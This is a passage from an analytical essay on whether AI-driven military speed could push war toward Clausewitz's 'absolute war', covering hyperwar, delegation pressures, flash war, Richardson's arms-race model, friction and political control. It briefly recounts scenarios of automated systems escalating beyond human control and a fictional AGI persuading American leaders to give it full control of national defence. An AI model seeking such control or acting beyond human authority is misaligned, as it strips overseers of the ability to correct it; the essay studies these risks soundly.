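Allen and Husain illustrate the idea with two fictional attacks on an American destroyer. In the first, set in January 2018, an undetected cyberattack blinds the ship's sensors and locks its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons then cripples the ship within minutes, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In the second, set in May 2027, defensive software blocks the intrusion within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and warns the rest of the fleet. Within ten seconds, the crew has been called to battle stations automatically. The captain releases a cloud of autonomous interceptors with a hand gesture, and the ship survives several hits. Afterwards he reflects that almost every step that needed a person had put the ship at risk.

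That story is fiction, and its authors chose the ending. By 2021 Allen was using a looser definition. He told a Defense Department audience that hyperwar meant the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies, according to a summary by the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) in Washington. Under that definition, hyperwar is a matter of degree, and almost any army that becomes faster is moving toward it.

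Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect a similar threshold, a "singularity" on the battlefield at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* describes Chinese writers who expect AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, and some who conclude that it will give a greater advantage to whoever moves first. But FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) notes that the PLA's newspaper has warned that autonomous decisions may cope badly with changing combat, where human intuition still matters.

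Estimates differ on when such a threshold might arrive. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might take several decades. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects it much sooner. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he ties it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. But he says a delay to AGI would make little difference, because the US military has enough recorded exercises and simulations to train systems specifically for war.

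### The reasons for waiting

Computers shorten the time an act of war takes, but they shorten the pauses between acts only if they also remove an army's reasons for waiting. Anyone making the argument therefore has to address each of those reasons separately.

Fatigue is the easiest restraint to remove. As Allen and Husain point out, people can make only so many decisions before they need rest, while a military can copy software onto as much cheap hardware as it likes. The robots they describe need energy and ammunition but no food or medical evacuation, and a force that loses its best "pilot" can load the same program into another aircraft. Such a force could keep attacking through the night, when Clausewitz's attacker camped on unfamiliar ground. It would still have to stop when it ran out of ammunition, so automation could delay the culminating point of an attack but not eliminate it.

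Fear affects how strong the defence is. Payne cites research showing that people value what they already hold above what they might gain, and gamble more readily when they are losing. He thinks this helps to explain why Clausewitz found defence stronger than attack. An AI system need not share this bias. An attacker also has the initiative, which might be enough to overwhelm a defender once the technology matures. Payne therefore expects AI to favour the offence.

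In the earlier example of two armies, A had a strength of 100 and B had 90, and defending added 20 to either, so neither had a reason to attack. If AI reduced the defender's advantage to 5, A could attack with 100 against 95, and the pause would end although neither side had grown stronger. If AI reduced it only to 11, A would face 101 and still have reason to wait. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the reduction, but Payne gives no estimate of how much of the defender's strength is psychological and how much comes from ground, fortifications and short supply lines, which AI does not change.

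Allen and Husain's second story even counts against the claim that AI favours attack, since the automated ship in it is the defender. A swarm of autonomous weapons attacks in both stories, and only the defending ship differs. The ship that depends on its crew's reactions is lost, while the automated one survives. This better supports the argument's third step, about the advantage of delegating.

The claim about ignorance seems to me the weakest of the set.

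Allen and Husain expect commanders to watch a whole theatre of war through networked sensors. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, goes further, imagining a superintelligent system with nearly perfect knowledge and almost no friction, though he accepts that complex events are too unpredictable for such a system to be perfect. Clausewitz believed that commanders usually overrate their enemies, so better information should lead some who are holding back for no good reason to act. It should also stop others from attacking an enemy they have underrated, as Prussia did in 1806.

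AI also creates a new kind of ignorance. Payne expects small differences in the quality of two sides' AI to be decisive, but neither side can be sure before a war whose AI is better. A commander might know the position of every enemy ship but have little idea how well the software aboard will fight. Payne thinks this leaves much room for brinkmanship and miscalculation. If he is right, AI would remove the ignorance that makes commanders cautious and add a kind that makes governments reckless. That would weaken restraint, but it is a different argument from the one about speed.

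### Machines without passions

Since feelings also escalate war, a force without them might be less violent. Compagnoni takes this possibility seriously. Two perfectly rational AI commanders could work out who would win a battle and decide not to fight it, or even agree to destroy their own forces in line with the predicted result. This would be the war by algebra that Clausewitz dismissed as a fantasy.

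It breaks down as soon as someone involved is angry. A human commander can overrule the calculation, and a human opponent can refuse to behave as it predicts. Compagnoni worries more about powerful systems that have no purposes of their own and do what people tell them. A government that expects such a system to attack relentlessly has to prepare an equally relentless defence, and he thinks this might lead to a "mindless acceleration of escalation and violence".

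Machines could remove the restraints without being aggressive, by carrying out an instruction after a person would have begun to doubt it. Scharre gives the example of telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. The order is vague, but soldiers can follow it because they understand what their government is trying to avoid. He is unsure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. Payne adds that people often discover what they want, and how badly they want it, only after the fighting starts. A system with fixed criteria for protecting its side's reputation might escalate to meet them even as its government began to care less about reputation and more about survival.

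### How close to the three conditions?

The boldest claim is in Ye's (2024) student essay, *On War: Clausewitz, Great Power Competition, and the Superintelligence Arms Race*, which argues that AGI, and the superintelligence that might follow it, would remove all three of the conditions that keep real war from the extreme. Attacks could be almost instantaneous, so war could break out without warning. New weapons of mass destruction could reduce war to a single short blow. The destruction, together with the winner's technological lead, could make the result permanent.

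Ye's case on isolation is incomplete. Two states can know each other well even if the attack is sudden, and Ye describes years of investment, export controls and hostile rhetoric between the United States and China. Clausewitz thought each side would learn about the other from this kind of history. A better defence of her claim is that such knowledge may go out of date. Payne suggests that AI could shift the balance of power between states with unprecedented speed, and Lacey imagines systems that rewrite themselves during the fighting and are perhaps ten times better at it by the end of the first day. What a government had learned about its opponent over a decade would then be a poor guide by that evening.

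The argument that AI could make simultaneous blows possible is stronger. Software might be able to coordinate thousands of separate attacks, which a human staff struggles to do. In Lacey's scenario, software agents attack the enemy's computers and satellites in the first seconds of a war, while thousands of drone swarms probe by air, land and sea. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what hit them. Millions more follow, and commanding agents redirect them between targets as losses mount.

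A state could use all those drones at once because it had already built them, but it could not do the same with the slow resources Clausewitz had in mind, which were its population, its allies and its unbuilt factories. Lacey concedes much of this. He writes that the loser of the opening battles may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that soldiers will then have to take and hold ground in the old way. So although Lacey believes that keeping people in or on the loop guarantees defeat, he does not believe that one blow would settle the war.

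Nuclear weapons are more likely to let a single attack decide a war. Payne suggests that shoals of underwater robots could make missile submarines harder to hide, and that AI could improve the chances of a successful first strike, especially against a small arsenal. A state that lost its means of retaliation in one attack might be unable to continue the war. Payne raised this as a possibility in 2018, and it depends as much on better sensors as on faster decisions.

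Ye's claim about finality depends on what AI researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one. If that happened, a defeated state might be unable to catch up. Without it, a defeated state could rebuild, copy the winner's methods and try again, as others have done before.

Governments prepare for the war they expect, so they might act as if the conditions held even when they didn't. If Chinese planners believe in a first-mover advantage, and American planners agree with Lacey that they could lose the first decisive battles before a president can decide anything, both have reason to prepare for one enormous opening blow, even if both are wrong.

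### Why governments would delegate anyway

A government that feared all this could simply keep people in charge. The argument's fourth step is meant to explain why it wouldn't.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a loop in which AI speeds up combat, people find it harder to make good decisions in time, and armed forces give AI more of the decisions, which speeds up combat again. This can happen without anyone wanting the end result. In the paper's illustrative story, a new weapon shortens the warning a country would have of an attack. The country's officers fear a surprise attack that would destroy their ability to respond, so they reluctantly hand control of retaliation to machines. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back.

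This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments might both prefer keeping human approval to seeing both abandon it. But each gains an edge by dropping it if its rival doesn't, and risks defeat by keeping it if its rival drops it. Dropping it looks better either way, so both do, and both end up less safe. A treaty could in principle prevent this, but Payne expects lasting trouble in defining the technology and checking compliance.

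Using rough figures, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders might be tempted to accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman weapons if the alternative were a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If we ignore the chance that they lose the war anyway, this choice lowers their expected losses unless they think losing control would be about ten times as bad as defeat, or worse. Most people would surely think human extinction far more than ten times as bad as losing a war, but a leader who expects defeat to mean the end of his country, or of himself, may not.

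*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario from Marine Corps University, shows how delegation could itself provoke a war. In it, an American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart, and they give it full control of national defence. Within twelve hours, the Chinese system treats the handover as a near-certain threat and attacks. The story is fanciful, but governments do watch one another's alert levels and command arrangements for signs of what they will do next.

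The dilemma arises only if delegating decisions to machines gives a force an advantage. Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) notes that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. After the second, the military in effect took the system out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. An unreliable machine can do a force more harm than a slow officer does. Scharre also told 80,000 Hours that armed forces are often conservative about such changes but eventually adopt what works on the battlefield. But he takes seriously a question he attributes to Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about how the United States should respond if a competitor's machines made worse decisions but made them faster. The pressure to delegate is therefore likely to be strongest where a late decision is useless, as it is against an incoming missile,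 and weaker where an error does more harm than a delay.

### Illustration: ten minutes in a strike cycle

Pressure to delegate can also build inside one headquarters, without any change of policy. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to strike a newly detected target. Identifying the target, checking it against other intelligence, choosing a weapon and sending the orders take 50 minutes, and an officer spends the other 10 deciding whether to approve the strike. Anyone trying to save time would start with the other steps, because halving the time they take would save 25 minutes, compared with five for halving hers.

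If AI cuts the 50 minutes to 1, the cycle takes 11 minutes, and the officer still takes 10 of them. Her share of the total has risen from 17 per cent to 91 per cent, so her time becomes the obvious thing to cut. Reducing it to one minute would shorten the cycle from 11 minutes to 2, making the force more than five times as fast, whereas before AI the same reduction would have shortened the cycle only from 60 minutes to 51.

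The numbers are invented, though Lacey's figures for American targeting software also imply a fiftyfold gain if one multiplies the fivefold and tenfold increases he reports. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. The part of a job that nobody has sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* draws the military conclusion for cyber operations, describing human review in some contexts as "the step that ensures we lose".

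That conclusion doesn't always follow. If the software prepares sixty strikes an hour and one officer can approve six, ten officers working in parallel can keep up. But extra officers can't shorten the ten minutes that each approval takes. That delay matters if the target is a missile launcher that will drive away after eight minutes, but it hardly matters if the target is a bridge.

A headquarters might also keep the officer but give her less time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report, argues that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping. In the example, the officer could still sign every strike after the cycle fell to two minutes, but she would have one minute to think instead of ten.

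### Flash war

A flash war is an extreme case of inadvertent escalation, in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can stop them. Neither government wants such a war, whereas both could want a hyperwar. Scharre, who used the term "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), took it from the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have set off in financial markets. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock whose price moves too quickly. Battlefields have no circuit breakers, and Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that nobody can call a timeout in a war.

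Automatic retaliation is the most direct route to a flash war. Hendrycks and colleagues point to MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system revealed by a leak in 2014. It would detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure by itself, and it might one day have struck back without human involvement. If several countries had such a policy, a false alarm in one could trigger a real attack on another, whose system would then retaliate as instructed. In the story Hendrycks and colleagues tell, the war ends before the people responsible work out how it began.

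*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a political reason why leaders might not stop such a cascade. In its scenario, leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter responses into the drones that guard their borders. One violation triggers a response that crosses another boundary, and so on. The leaders then find the process hard to reverse, partly for practical reasons and partly because backing down would look weak to their own voters. The drones are carrying out political decisions throughout, but the leaders made those decisions in advance, when threats seemed to carry little risk.

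Lacey argues that people, not machines, must decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. Yet he also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first. Those systems would have to judge whether an attack had begun, and a false alarm could cause them to get this wrong. Unless self-defence is limited to shooting down incoming weapons, Lacey's rule lets a machine start a war by mistake.

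After that, in Lacey's account, people have little further influence. The commander's intent, a document perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, would govern every decision the system made, and the system would lack any moral limit the writers forgot to include. Clausewitz thought that war always lasts long enough for a guiding intelligence to influence it. Lacey would place nearly all of that guidance before the fighting starts.

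### Illustration: Richardson's arms race

Speed alone does not make a process run away. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised a simple model of arms races that shows what else it takes. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two rival states. They change over time according to two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

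The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* measure restraint, which Richardson associated with the cost and fatigue of carrying one's own arms. This restraint grows with the arsenal. The terms *g* and *h* are standing grievances that would lead each state to arm even if the other had no arms.

The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and runs away if *kl* is greater. When the two states are alike, for example, each extra unit of arms on both sides adds *k* to the pressure to arm and *a* to the pressure to stop, so the race runs away only if *k* is greater than *a*.

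Take *k* = *l* = 0.8 and *a* = *b* = 1, with both grievances at 1 and both states starting from nothing. Machine speed can then enter the model in two ways:

| Case | *kl* and *ab* | Arms of each state at time 5 | At time 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.64 and 1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | Settles at 5 |
| Reactions and restraints both doubled | 2.56 and 4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | Settles at 2.5 |
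| Only reactions doubled | 2.56 and 1 | 32 | 671 | Grows without limit |

Doubling only the reactions makes the race escalate without limit, but doubling all four terms keeps it stable. It then settles at a lower level, because the restraints are stronger and the grievances are unchanged. If the grievances double as well, the race settles at 5 again, in half the time.

With these values, the race becomes unstable once both states' reactions rise by more than a quarter. It also becomes unstable if only one state doubles its reaction, because *kl* is then 1.28, though the growth is much slower. A government that kept all its own procedures could still end up in a runaway race because its rival had automated.

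Richardson's model described arms budgets over years, so applying it to attacks over minutes is only an analogy. The model has no upper limit, whereas real arsenals run out. Its states also react by formula without considering the consequences, which describes governments crudely but fits two automated defence systems rather better.

Speed is therefore dangerous when reactions get faster and restraints do not. Some restraints speed up automatically, because a force that fires twice as fast runs out of ammunition in half the time and wears out its drones sooner. Other restraints stay slow. Faster military software does not make a cabinet meet or an ally object much sooner, and a frightened public still has to hear that something has happened before it can demand an end to it.

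## Theoretical replies: friction and politics remain

Richardson's arms race grows without limit only if reactions speed up and restraints do not. Critics of the argument from machine speed mostly accept that reactions will get faster but doubt that the restraints are so fragile. They give four replies: pauses were never the main limit on war, friction will survive automation, small political aims can keep a war small at any speed, and governments can write their policy into machines beforehand.

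### Pauses explain only part of the gap

Clausewitz himself says in Book VIII that pauses are "not nearly sufficient" to account for wars as he found them. He thought most wars were hardly more than an angry feeling on both sides. Each side armed to protect itself and frighten the other, and struck when it saw an opening. The non-conducting medium, the mass of other interests a state has to look after, held such wars back. Faster targeting does not stop a government from worrying about interests such as its trade, its allies and its budget.

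This is a good answer to the strong claim that machines could produce absolute war, because removing one restraint leaves the others in place. It is a weaker answer to the modest claim that machines could bring war closer to that extreme, because pauses could explain much of the gap between real and absolute war without explaining all of it. In the opening chapter of Book I, which is probably later work, Clausewitz still expects unbroken fighting to push war back towards the extreme, though he doesn't say how far.

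The restraints may also depend on one another. Suppose a cabinet reconsiders a war at every pause, and each review has a one-in-five chance of ending it. The chance that a review ends the war is about 89 per cent with ten pauses, but only 20 per cent with one. Removing pauses would therefore weaken political restraint too, even if nobody's opinion of the war changed, because ministers would have fewer occasions to act on their doubts. Limits that the government set before the war, such as the size of its army, would still hold.

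### Machines bring friction of their own

Gardner expects friction to last as long as people take part in war, however much technology changes its sources. In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer, thinks that machines will reduce the trouble that tired and frightened people cause in combat but will add new sources of friction. Equipment will break down, algorithms will degrade, and a system that learns during a war may learn something its owners never intended. Machines will also interact unpredictably with the enemy's machines and sometimes with their own side's. Hoffman thinks senior commanders should get clearer intelligence, but they may miscalculate badly if someone has tampered with their data.

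Something similar happened near the end of the twentieth century, when American defence leaders promised that "network-centric warfare" would link their forces together and let them share information as never before. The results fell short, and one commentator said, as an essay in War on the Rocks recalls, that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. *1+1 ≠ 2* uses the term "digital friction" for the unforeseen resistance that carefully engineered algorithms meet on a battlefield. Another essay in War on the Rocks points out that machines also need rest and refitting, a counterpart to physical exhaustion.

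In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay offers a reason to expect failures like these more in war than elsewhere. The impressive uses of AI have mostly come from commerce, where companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and courts and laws that keep conditions fairly stable. War is rare, full of misleading information, and subject to no higher authority, so a system that does well in commerce may do badly in war.

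Lindsay also objects to imagining a machine in a soldier's place while everything else stays the same. New technology usually needs other things around it. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages only with the help of roads, repair shops and petrol stations. A swarm of AI drones might quickly defeat a company of modern soldiers, but that company would probably have changed its equipment and methods before the swarm arrived. Armies will need more procedures, data management and coordination to make AI work, and Lindsay expects the resulting complexity to become unmanageable. He points to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its planners justified automation by the speed at which the system would have to act, much as writers on hyperwar do now, but the system never got beyond research.

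Lindsay, writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. His argument about institutions has held up better than the joke, but it applies unevenly. Shooting down a missile is a narrow task that engineers can rehearse thousands of times, but a country might have to judge only twice in a generation whether an enemy government is about to give in. Simulations can supply some of the missing practice, as Lacey hopes, but only for the kind of war their designers expect.

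Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make the most sweeping objection. They argue that command depends on abduction, reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best fits it, while machine learning depends on induction, generalising from past cases. If an enemy division stops using its radios, an analyst using induction might expect a retreat because radio silence came before one in eight of the last ten exercises. An analyst using abduction would ask why this particular commander would go silent tonight, and might suspect that he knows about this pattern and wants his opponent to expect a retreat. Hunter and Bowen hold that one form of reasoning cannot substitute for the other, so more data or computing power will not make machine learning capable of abduction.

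That conclusion is too strong for present systems. Language models now propose explanations for faults in computer programs, test them and discard the ones that fail, which is hard to describe as mere generalisation from past cases. The practical difficulty Hunter and Bowen identify is still serious, because a commander who guesses wrongly about an enemy's intentions may get no second attempt. But their argument concerns whether machines should command, and a machine that commands badly can still act quickly. If governments overrate AI, as Hunter and Bowen believe many do, they may delegate to it anyway.

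### When friction adds to the violence

Friction restrained the armies Clausewitz knew largely because a breakdown usually prevented action. When an order didn't arrive, the battalion stayed where it was. Automation can reverse this, depending on what a system does when it receives no signal. Suppose a radio link fails one time in ten. If a weapon attacks only when it receives an order, the failures prevent ten of every 100 attacks a commander orders. If it attacks unless it receives an order to stop, ten of every 100 attacks the commander cancels still happen.

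The effect of ignorance can also reverse. Clausewitz argued that poor information delays action more often than it hastens it, because people tend to overrate the enemy. That holds if defence is stronger than attack, since a general who thinks his opponent is formidable will stay on the defensive. But where striking first brings a large advantage, the same mistake gives him a reason to attack at once, before his opponent does.

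A malfunction can also look deliberate. If a drone loses its link and drifts over a border, it looks much like one sent to probe the defences when it appears on the other side's radar. Simulated crises can use such accidents to test behaviour, and in a real crisis the people watching the radar might have very little time to find out what happened. Hoffman worries that suspected cyberattacks would make commanders distrust their own command systems, and that the distrust could spread to the public if an enemy attacked banks, hospital records or air traffic control. A government that no longer trusts its own instruments might wait for better information, or it might assume that a larger attack is already coming.

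The persistence of friction is therefore a poor reason for confidence. Friction makes a perfectly executed machine war unlikely, which counts against the most extreme versions of hyperwar, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a war starts or escalates by mistake, and may increase it.

### A fast war for a small aim

A government's aims do not have to grow because its weapons are faster. A navy that wants to drive a few patrol boats away from a reef might do it in four minutes rather than four days, and then stop. Clausewitz held that a small demand usually meets little resistance and so calls for little effort, and this reasoning does not depend on the pace of the fighting.

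Automation might even strengthen this restraint. Clausewitz adds that the political object governs the effort more fully when the people are indifferent and there is little hostility between the two states. Hoffman expects the public to feel less involved in a war that robots fight. Together, these points suggest that governments could match their effort to their aims more closely, with fewer citizens demanding revenge for the dead.

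Hoffman warns that if few soldiers are at risk, leaders may find it easier to start "cabinet wars", which a government fights over minor interests with little public involvement. They may also keep these wars going for longer. Lindsay likewise expects chronic limited conflicts in which suffering goes largely unnoticed. Either outcome would be grim but close to the opposite of absolute war, because wars might become more frequent and longer while each stayed well below the extreme.

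Yet a small political aim does not always allow a small military one. Clausewitz notes that some political objects are unsuitable as military targets, so the army has to pursue an equivalent that can be traded for them at the peace. This equivalent sometimes has to be much larger than the political object. For example, a state that wants its neighbour to lift a tariff might have to seize a port to trade for the tariff's removal.

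The other side also has to recognise that the aim is small. If the navy at the reef first blinds every radar along the coast to protect its ships, the coastal state sees what looks like the start of an invasion. In a slow war, it could watch for landing craft over the next few days, but if it has to respond within minutes, the attacker's small aim does little to reassure it.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) examines future war through the human motives of fear, honour and interest, and describes people as the flawed ghosts that give machines their purpose. A reef may matter very little to a government's interests but a great deal to its honour, which is how the trifling quarrels Clausewitz mentioned can escalate out of all proportion.

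Richardson's model shows more exactly when small aims limit a war. Suppose the standing grievances represent the two states' aims, and both are cut from 1 to 0.1. With the original values, the race settles at 0.5 instead of 5. But when only the reactions are doubled, the race still grows without limit, reaching 671 at about time 13.8 instead of time 10. Smaller aims therefore make a war proportionately smaller if the contest is stable, but only delay its growth slightly if it is unstable.

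### Can a government decide in advance?

The last reply is that ministers who have no time to exercise political control during an attack can set limits beforehand and have engineers write them into the machines. Compagnoni accepts that AI systems without consciousness can be made to act within policy limits, though he thinks this still leaves policy with a smaller role once the conflict has started. Hoffman thinks some advance delegation is plainly necessary, because cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles leave leaders so little time.

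In section 23 of his opening chapter, Clausewitz makes a comparison that fits this proposal uncomfortably well. He likens a war no longer controlled by policy to a mine as it explodes, which can take only the direction "given to it by preparatory arrangements". Mines in his day were tunnels that engineers dug under enemy fortifications and packed with gunpowder.

Clausewitz rejects this as a description of real war. But the mine in his comparison is a means of carrying out somebody's policy. An officer chose the wall, and engineers decided where to dig and how much powder to use. Clausewitz still uses it as his example of a war that has escaped political control, which implies that preparation is not enough for such control.

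One can reasonably argue that delegating decisions in advance is still a form of political control. No cabinet approves every shot. In Clausewitz's time, a captain sailing under written orders might be out of contact for months, yet his government could still reasonably claim to control its navy. Rules made in peacetime may even be more political than decisions made in a crisis, because ministers have time to argue over them, consult allies and ask lawyers. A minister who is woken and has four minutes to decide can do none of this. A machine might also follow those rules more strictly than a frightened crew would. Hoffman similarly writes that warfare will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and maintain the machines.

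The case against starts from Clausewitz's view that policy should exert a "continuous influence" during a war. He expected the political aim itself to change as the means changed. A government may discover on the third day that the province it wanted isn't worth the losses, but an instruction written a year earlier can't reflect that discovery. The captain with his sealed orders could at least notice that they no longer made sense, and hesitate.

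Two governments also write their rules separately. Each can test its own system against the responses it expects, but the course of a war depends on how the two sets of rules interact, and neither cabinet has approved the combination. Cautious limits on both sides could together produce an exchange neither would have accepted. Hoffman asks whether such rapid decisions would delegate political direction to machines, weaken it or eliminate it, and concludes that faster forms of attack could weaken it by forcing governments to delegate their response to lower levels.

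Whether a government keeps the influence over war that Clausewitz described depends largely on what it can still decide after the machine has acted. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile follows arrangements made in advance as strictly as any mine, but ministers can still choose between a protest and a war afterwards, so they continue to guide the larger process. An automatic system that answers an attack by destroying the enemy's command centres also follows decisions made in advance. Here the government loses its influence, because by the time ministers meet, they can no longer make the most important choice and there may be nobody on the other side to negotiate with.

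The scope of what people delegate to a machine therefore matters at least as much as the machine's speed. A limit on the area, the number of shots or the duration returns the decision to people after a fixed amount of damage. If the machine is instead told to continue until the enemy stops, the end of the fighting depends on the enemy or his software.

### Mearsheimer on wars that escape their limits

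All of this assumes that politics, if it survives, will hold war back. Mearsheimer (2025), a political scientist at the University of Chicago and a leading realist, doubts it. In *War and International Politics*, he argues that conflict is built into politics and that limited wars between great powers tend to become "absolute or total" ones, by which he means wars that aim at decisive victory. He conflates absolute war with total war, and the wars he describes fall far short of the pure extreme in Clausewitz's Book I, but they are enough for a catastrophe if the countries involved have nuclear weapons.

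Mearsheimer begins with passion. Killing makes each side hate the other, and leaders have strong reason to encourage the hatred because they need people to fight. Nationalism then turns into what he calls hypernationalism, the belief that the other nation is both inferior and dangerous and must be treated harshly. By the end of the Pacific war, Japan and the United States were each depicting the other's people as nearly subhuman. Leaders must control a war to limit it, but the feelings they stir up to fight it can make limits impossible to defend.

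Clausewitz thought this conflict between passion and policy was uncommon. In section 25 of his opening chapter, he concedes that popular feeling might sometimes be hard to keep under political control. But he argues that great exertions usually imply an equally ambitious government plan, and that if the plan is small, the public will need stirring up rather than holding back. Mearsheimer would have to reply that a war creates feelings that didn't exist when the government made its plan. Clausewitz partly agrees, since he also says that even a war that does not arise from feelings still affects them.

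Mearsheimer's next cause of escalation is the outlook of soldiers. Generals are not especially eager for war, but once in one they tend to want to use force quickly and massively, and they resent civilian interference. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff under Bismarck, said that "At the moment of mobilization the political adviser should fall silent". The adviser was to speak again only after the enemy's complete defeat. Clausewitz thought this contrary to common sense. In Book VIII, in the English text on Bibliomania, he calls policy "the intelligent faculty" and war only its instrument. A government that put all its guidance into its machines before a war would be giving them the freedom Moltke wanted for his generals.

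Mearsheimer then describes how a war can escalate as it goes on. Success tempts leaders to expand their aims. The United States entered the Korean War in June 1950 to restore the border at the 38th parallel, but after landing at Inchon in September it invaded the North, expecting that neither China nor the Soviet Union would intervene. Failure has a similar effect, because commanders promise that escalation will rescue the situation. Richard Nixon inherited a war in Vietnam that was going badly, secretly began bombing Cambodia in March 1969 and sent ground troops there the following year. If a war is long and losses are heavy, leaders are inclined to attack the enemy's civilians, as the Allies did with their starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War.

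Finally, leaders can escalate inadvertently by approving a long list of targets without understanding how threatening the strikes will seem. Civilian control does not solve this problem, because civilians often know little about the details of military operations and would presumably know even less about targeting software.

These mechanisms depend on speed in different ways. Wars of attrition against civilians begin when victory doesn't come quickly, so a machine-speed war would avoid them if it ended in a week, but not if its fast opening settled nothing. The expansion of war aims after success took only weeks in Korea after the landing at Inchon, and nobody knows how fast it would happen in a war whose first battle lasted an hour. Inadvertent escalation is the most sensitive to speed, because it takes time to ask an adversary what a strike meant or to explain one's own.

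Mearsheimer illustrates a tendency but doesn't measure it, which weakens his case. He doesn't count the limited wars that stayed limited, and he accepts that political leaders can sometimes prevent unwanted escalation. He also acknowledges that civilian control of the military has generally been the rule for the past century. His Korean example is evidence both for and against his case. Almost every senior American commander disagreed with the policy of limited hostilities, according to a historian of that war whom he quotes, but Washington kept the policy.

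### Control is not the same as moderation

"Politics remains" can mean either that political leaders can still direct a war or that their direction makes it less violent, and much of the argument over AI and absolute war goes wrong because of this ambiguity. Leaders can direct a war without making it less violent. In Korea, they were in control both when they widened the war in the autumn of 1950 and when they later insisted on limits that their generals disliked.

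Translation adds to the confusion. Clausewitz's word *Politik* can mean "policy" or "politics", and Michael Howard and Peter Paret, whose English translation most scholars quote, usually chose "policy". The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007) treats this as more than semantics. "Policy" suggests a government calmly fitting means to ends, while "politics" also includes rivalry, ambition and hatred. Mearsheimer's claim that politics can undermine political control sounds contradictory if "politics" means only policy, but quite ordinary if it has the broader meaning.

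Clausewitz warned against equating policy with restraint. In section 26, he compares policy to the intelligence of a state, which must account for every situation, including one that makes a great war necessary. A violent war looks less political because its military and political aims coincide. He says a half-hearted war would be more political only if policy meant a cautious and dishonest cunning "averse from violence".

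The world wars supply examples. In September 1914, Britain, France and Russia agreed not to make peace separately, which expanded their war aims. By March 1915, Britain had accepted that Russia could take Istanbul and control the straits if the allies won. In January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the policy of unconditional surrender, partly to placate Stalin, who was demanding a second front in Europe. According to IRSEM's *How Do Wars End?*, the pursuit of peace through victory required the allies in both wars to intensify the fighting. Statesmen made these decisions for political reasons and had months to think about them.

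Control and moderation can therefore vary separately:

| Can political leaders direct events? | Effect on the violence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reduces it | Washington keeps the Korean War limited against its commanders' wishes |
| Yes | Increases it | Roosevelt and Churchill demand unconditional surrender |
| No | Reduces it | A broken radio link stops an attack that the government ordered |
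| No | Increases it | An automatic system retaliates after a false alarm |

Critics who say that war will remain political mainly deny that AI will bring about the last case. Even if they are right, a government could still choose to make a war extreme, and machines might make that easier. In Clausewitz's account, a ruler's orders pass through officials, officers and soldiers who may be tired, doubtful or slow, which weakens even a determined policy. Reliable machines would carry out the same orders with fewer people in between, giving the ruler more control over the war and removing one of the restraints on it.

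The same machines could also help a government that wanted to stop fighting. In 1806, an order to cease fire travelled by horse, and men kept dying until it arrived. A modern government with working communications could, in principle, halt thousands of drones within seconds, without having to persuade officers who wanted to fight on. But it would need to have kept the ability to send that order, and it would need a reason to think the enemy's machines would stop too.

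## Historical evidence from 1914, nuclear weapons and automated markets

Before AI, other technologies also seemed to take events out of human control. Writers have said this of the railways that carried Europe's armies to war in 1914, of nuclear missiles, and of the trading programs that briefly crashed American share prices on 6 May 2010. Governments had days to act in 1914, a Soviet officer watching for missiles in 1983 had minutes, and traders in 2010 had seconds. Each time, someone or something still called a halt, but the halts worked in very different ways.

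### Mobilisation by railway

Most of the soldiers who went to war in August 1914 had been civilians in July. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, sent them to depots for uniforms and rifles, and took them to the frontier by train with their horses, guns and food. A railway line can carry only so many trains an hour, so staff officers worked out beforehand which unit would board which train and when. According to a narrative quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), Germany's mobilisation used 11,000 trains, timed to pass certain points every ten minutes. Holding one train back would delay those behind it.

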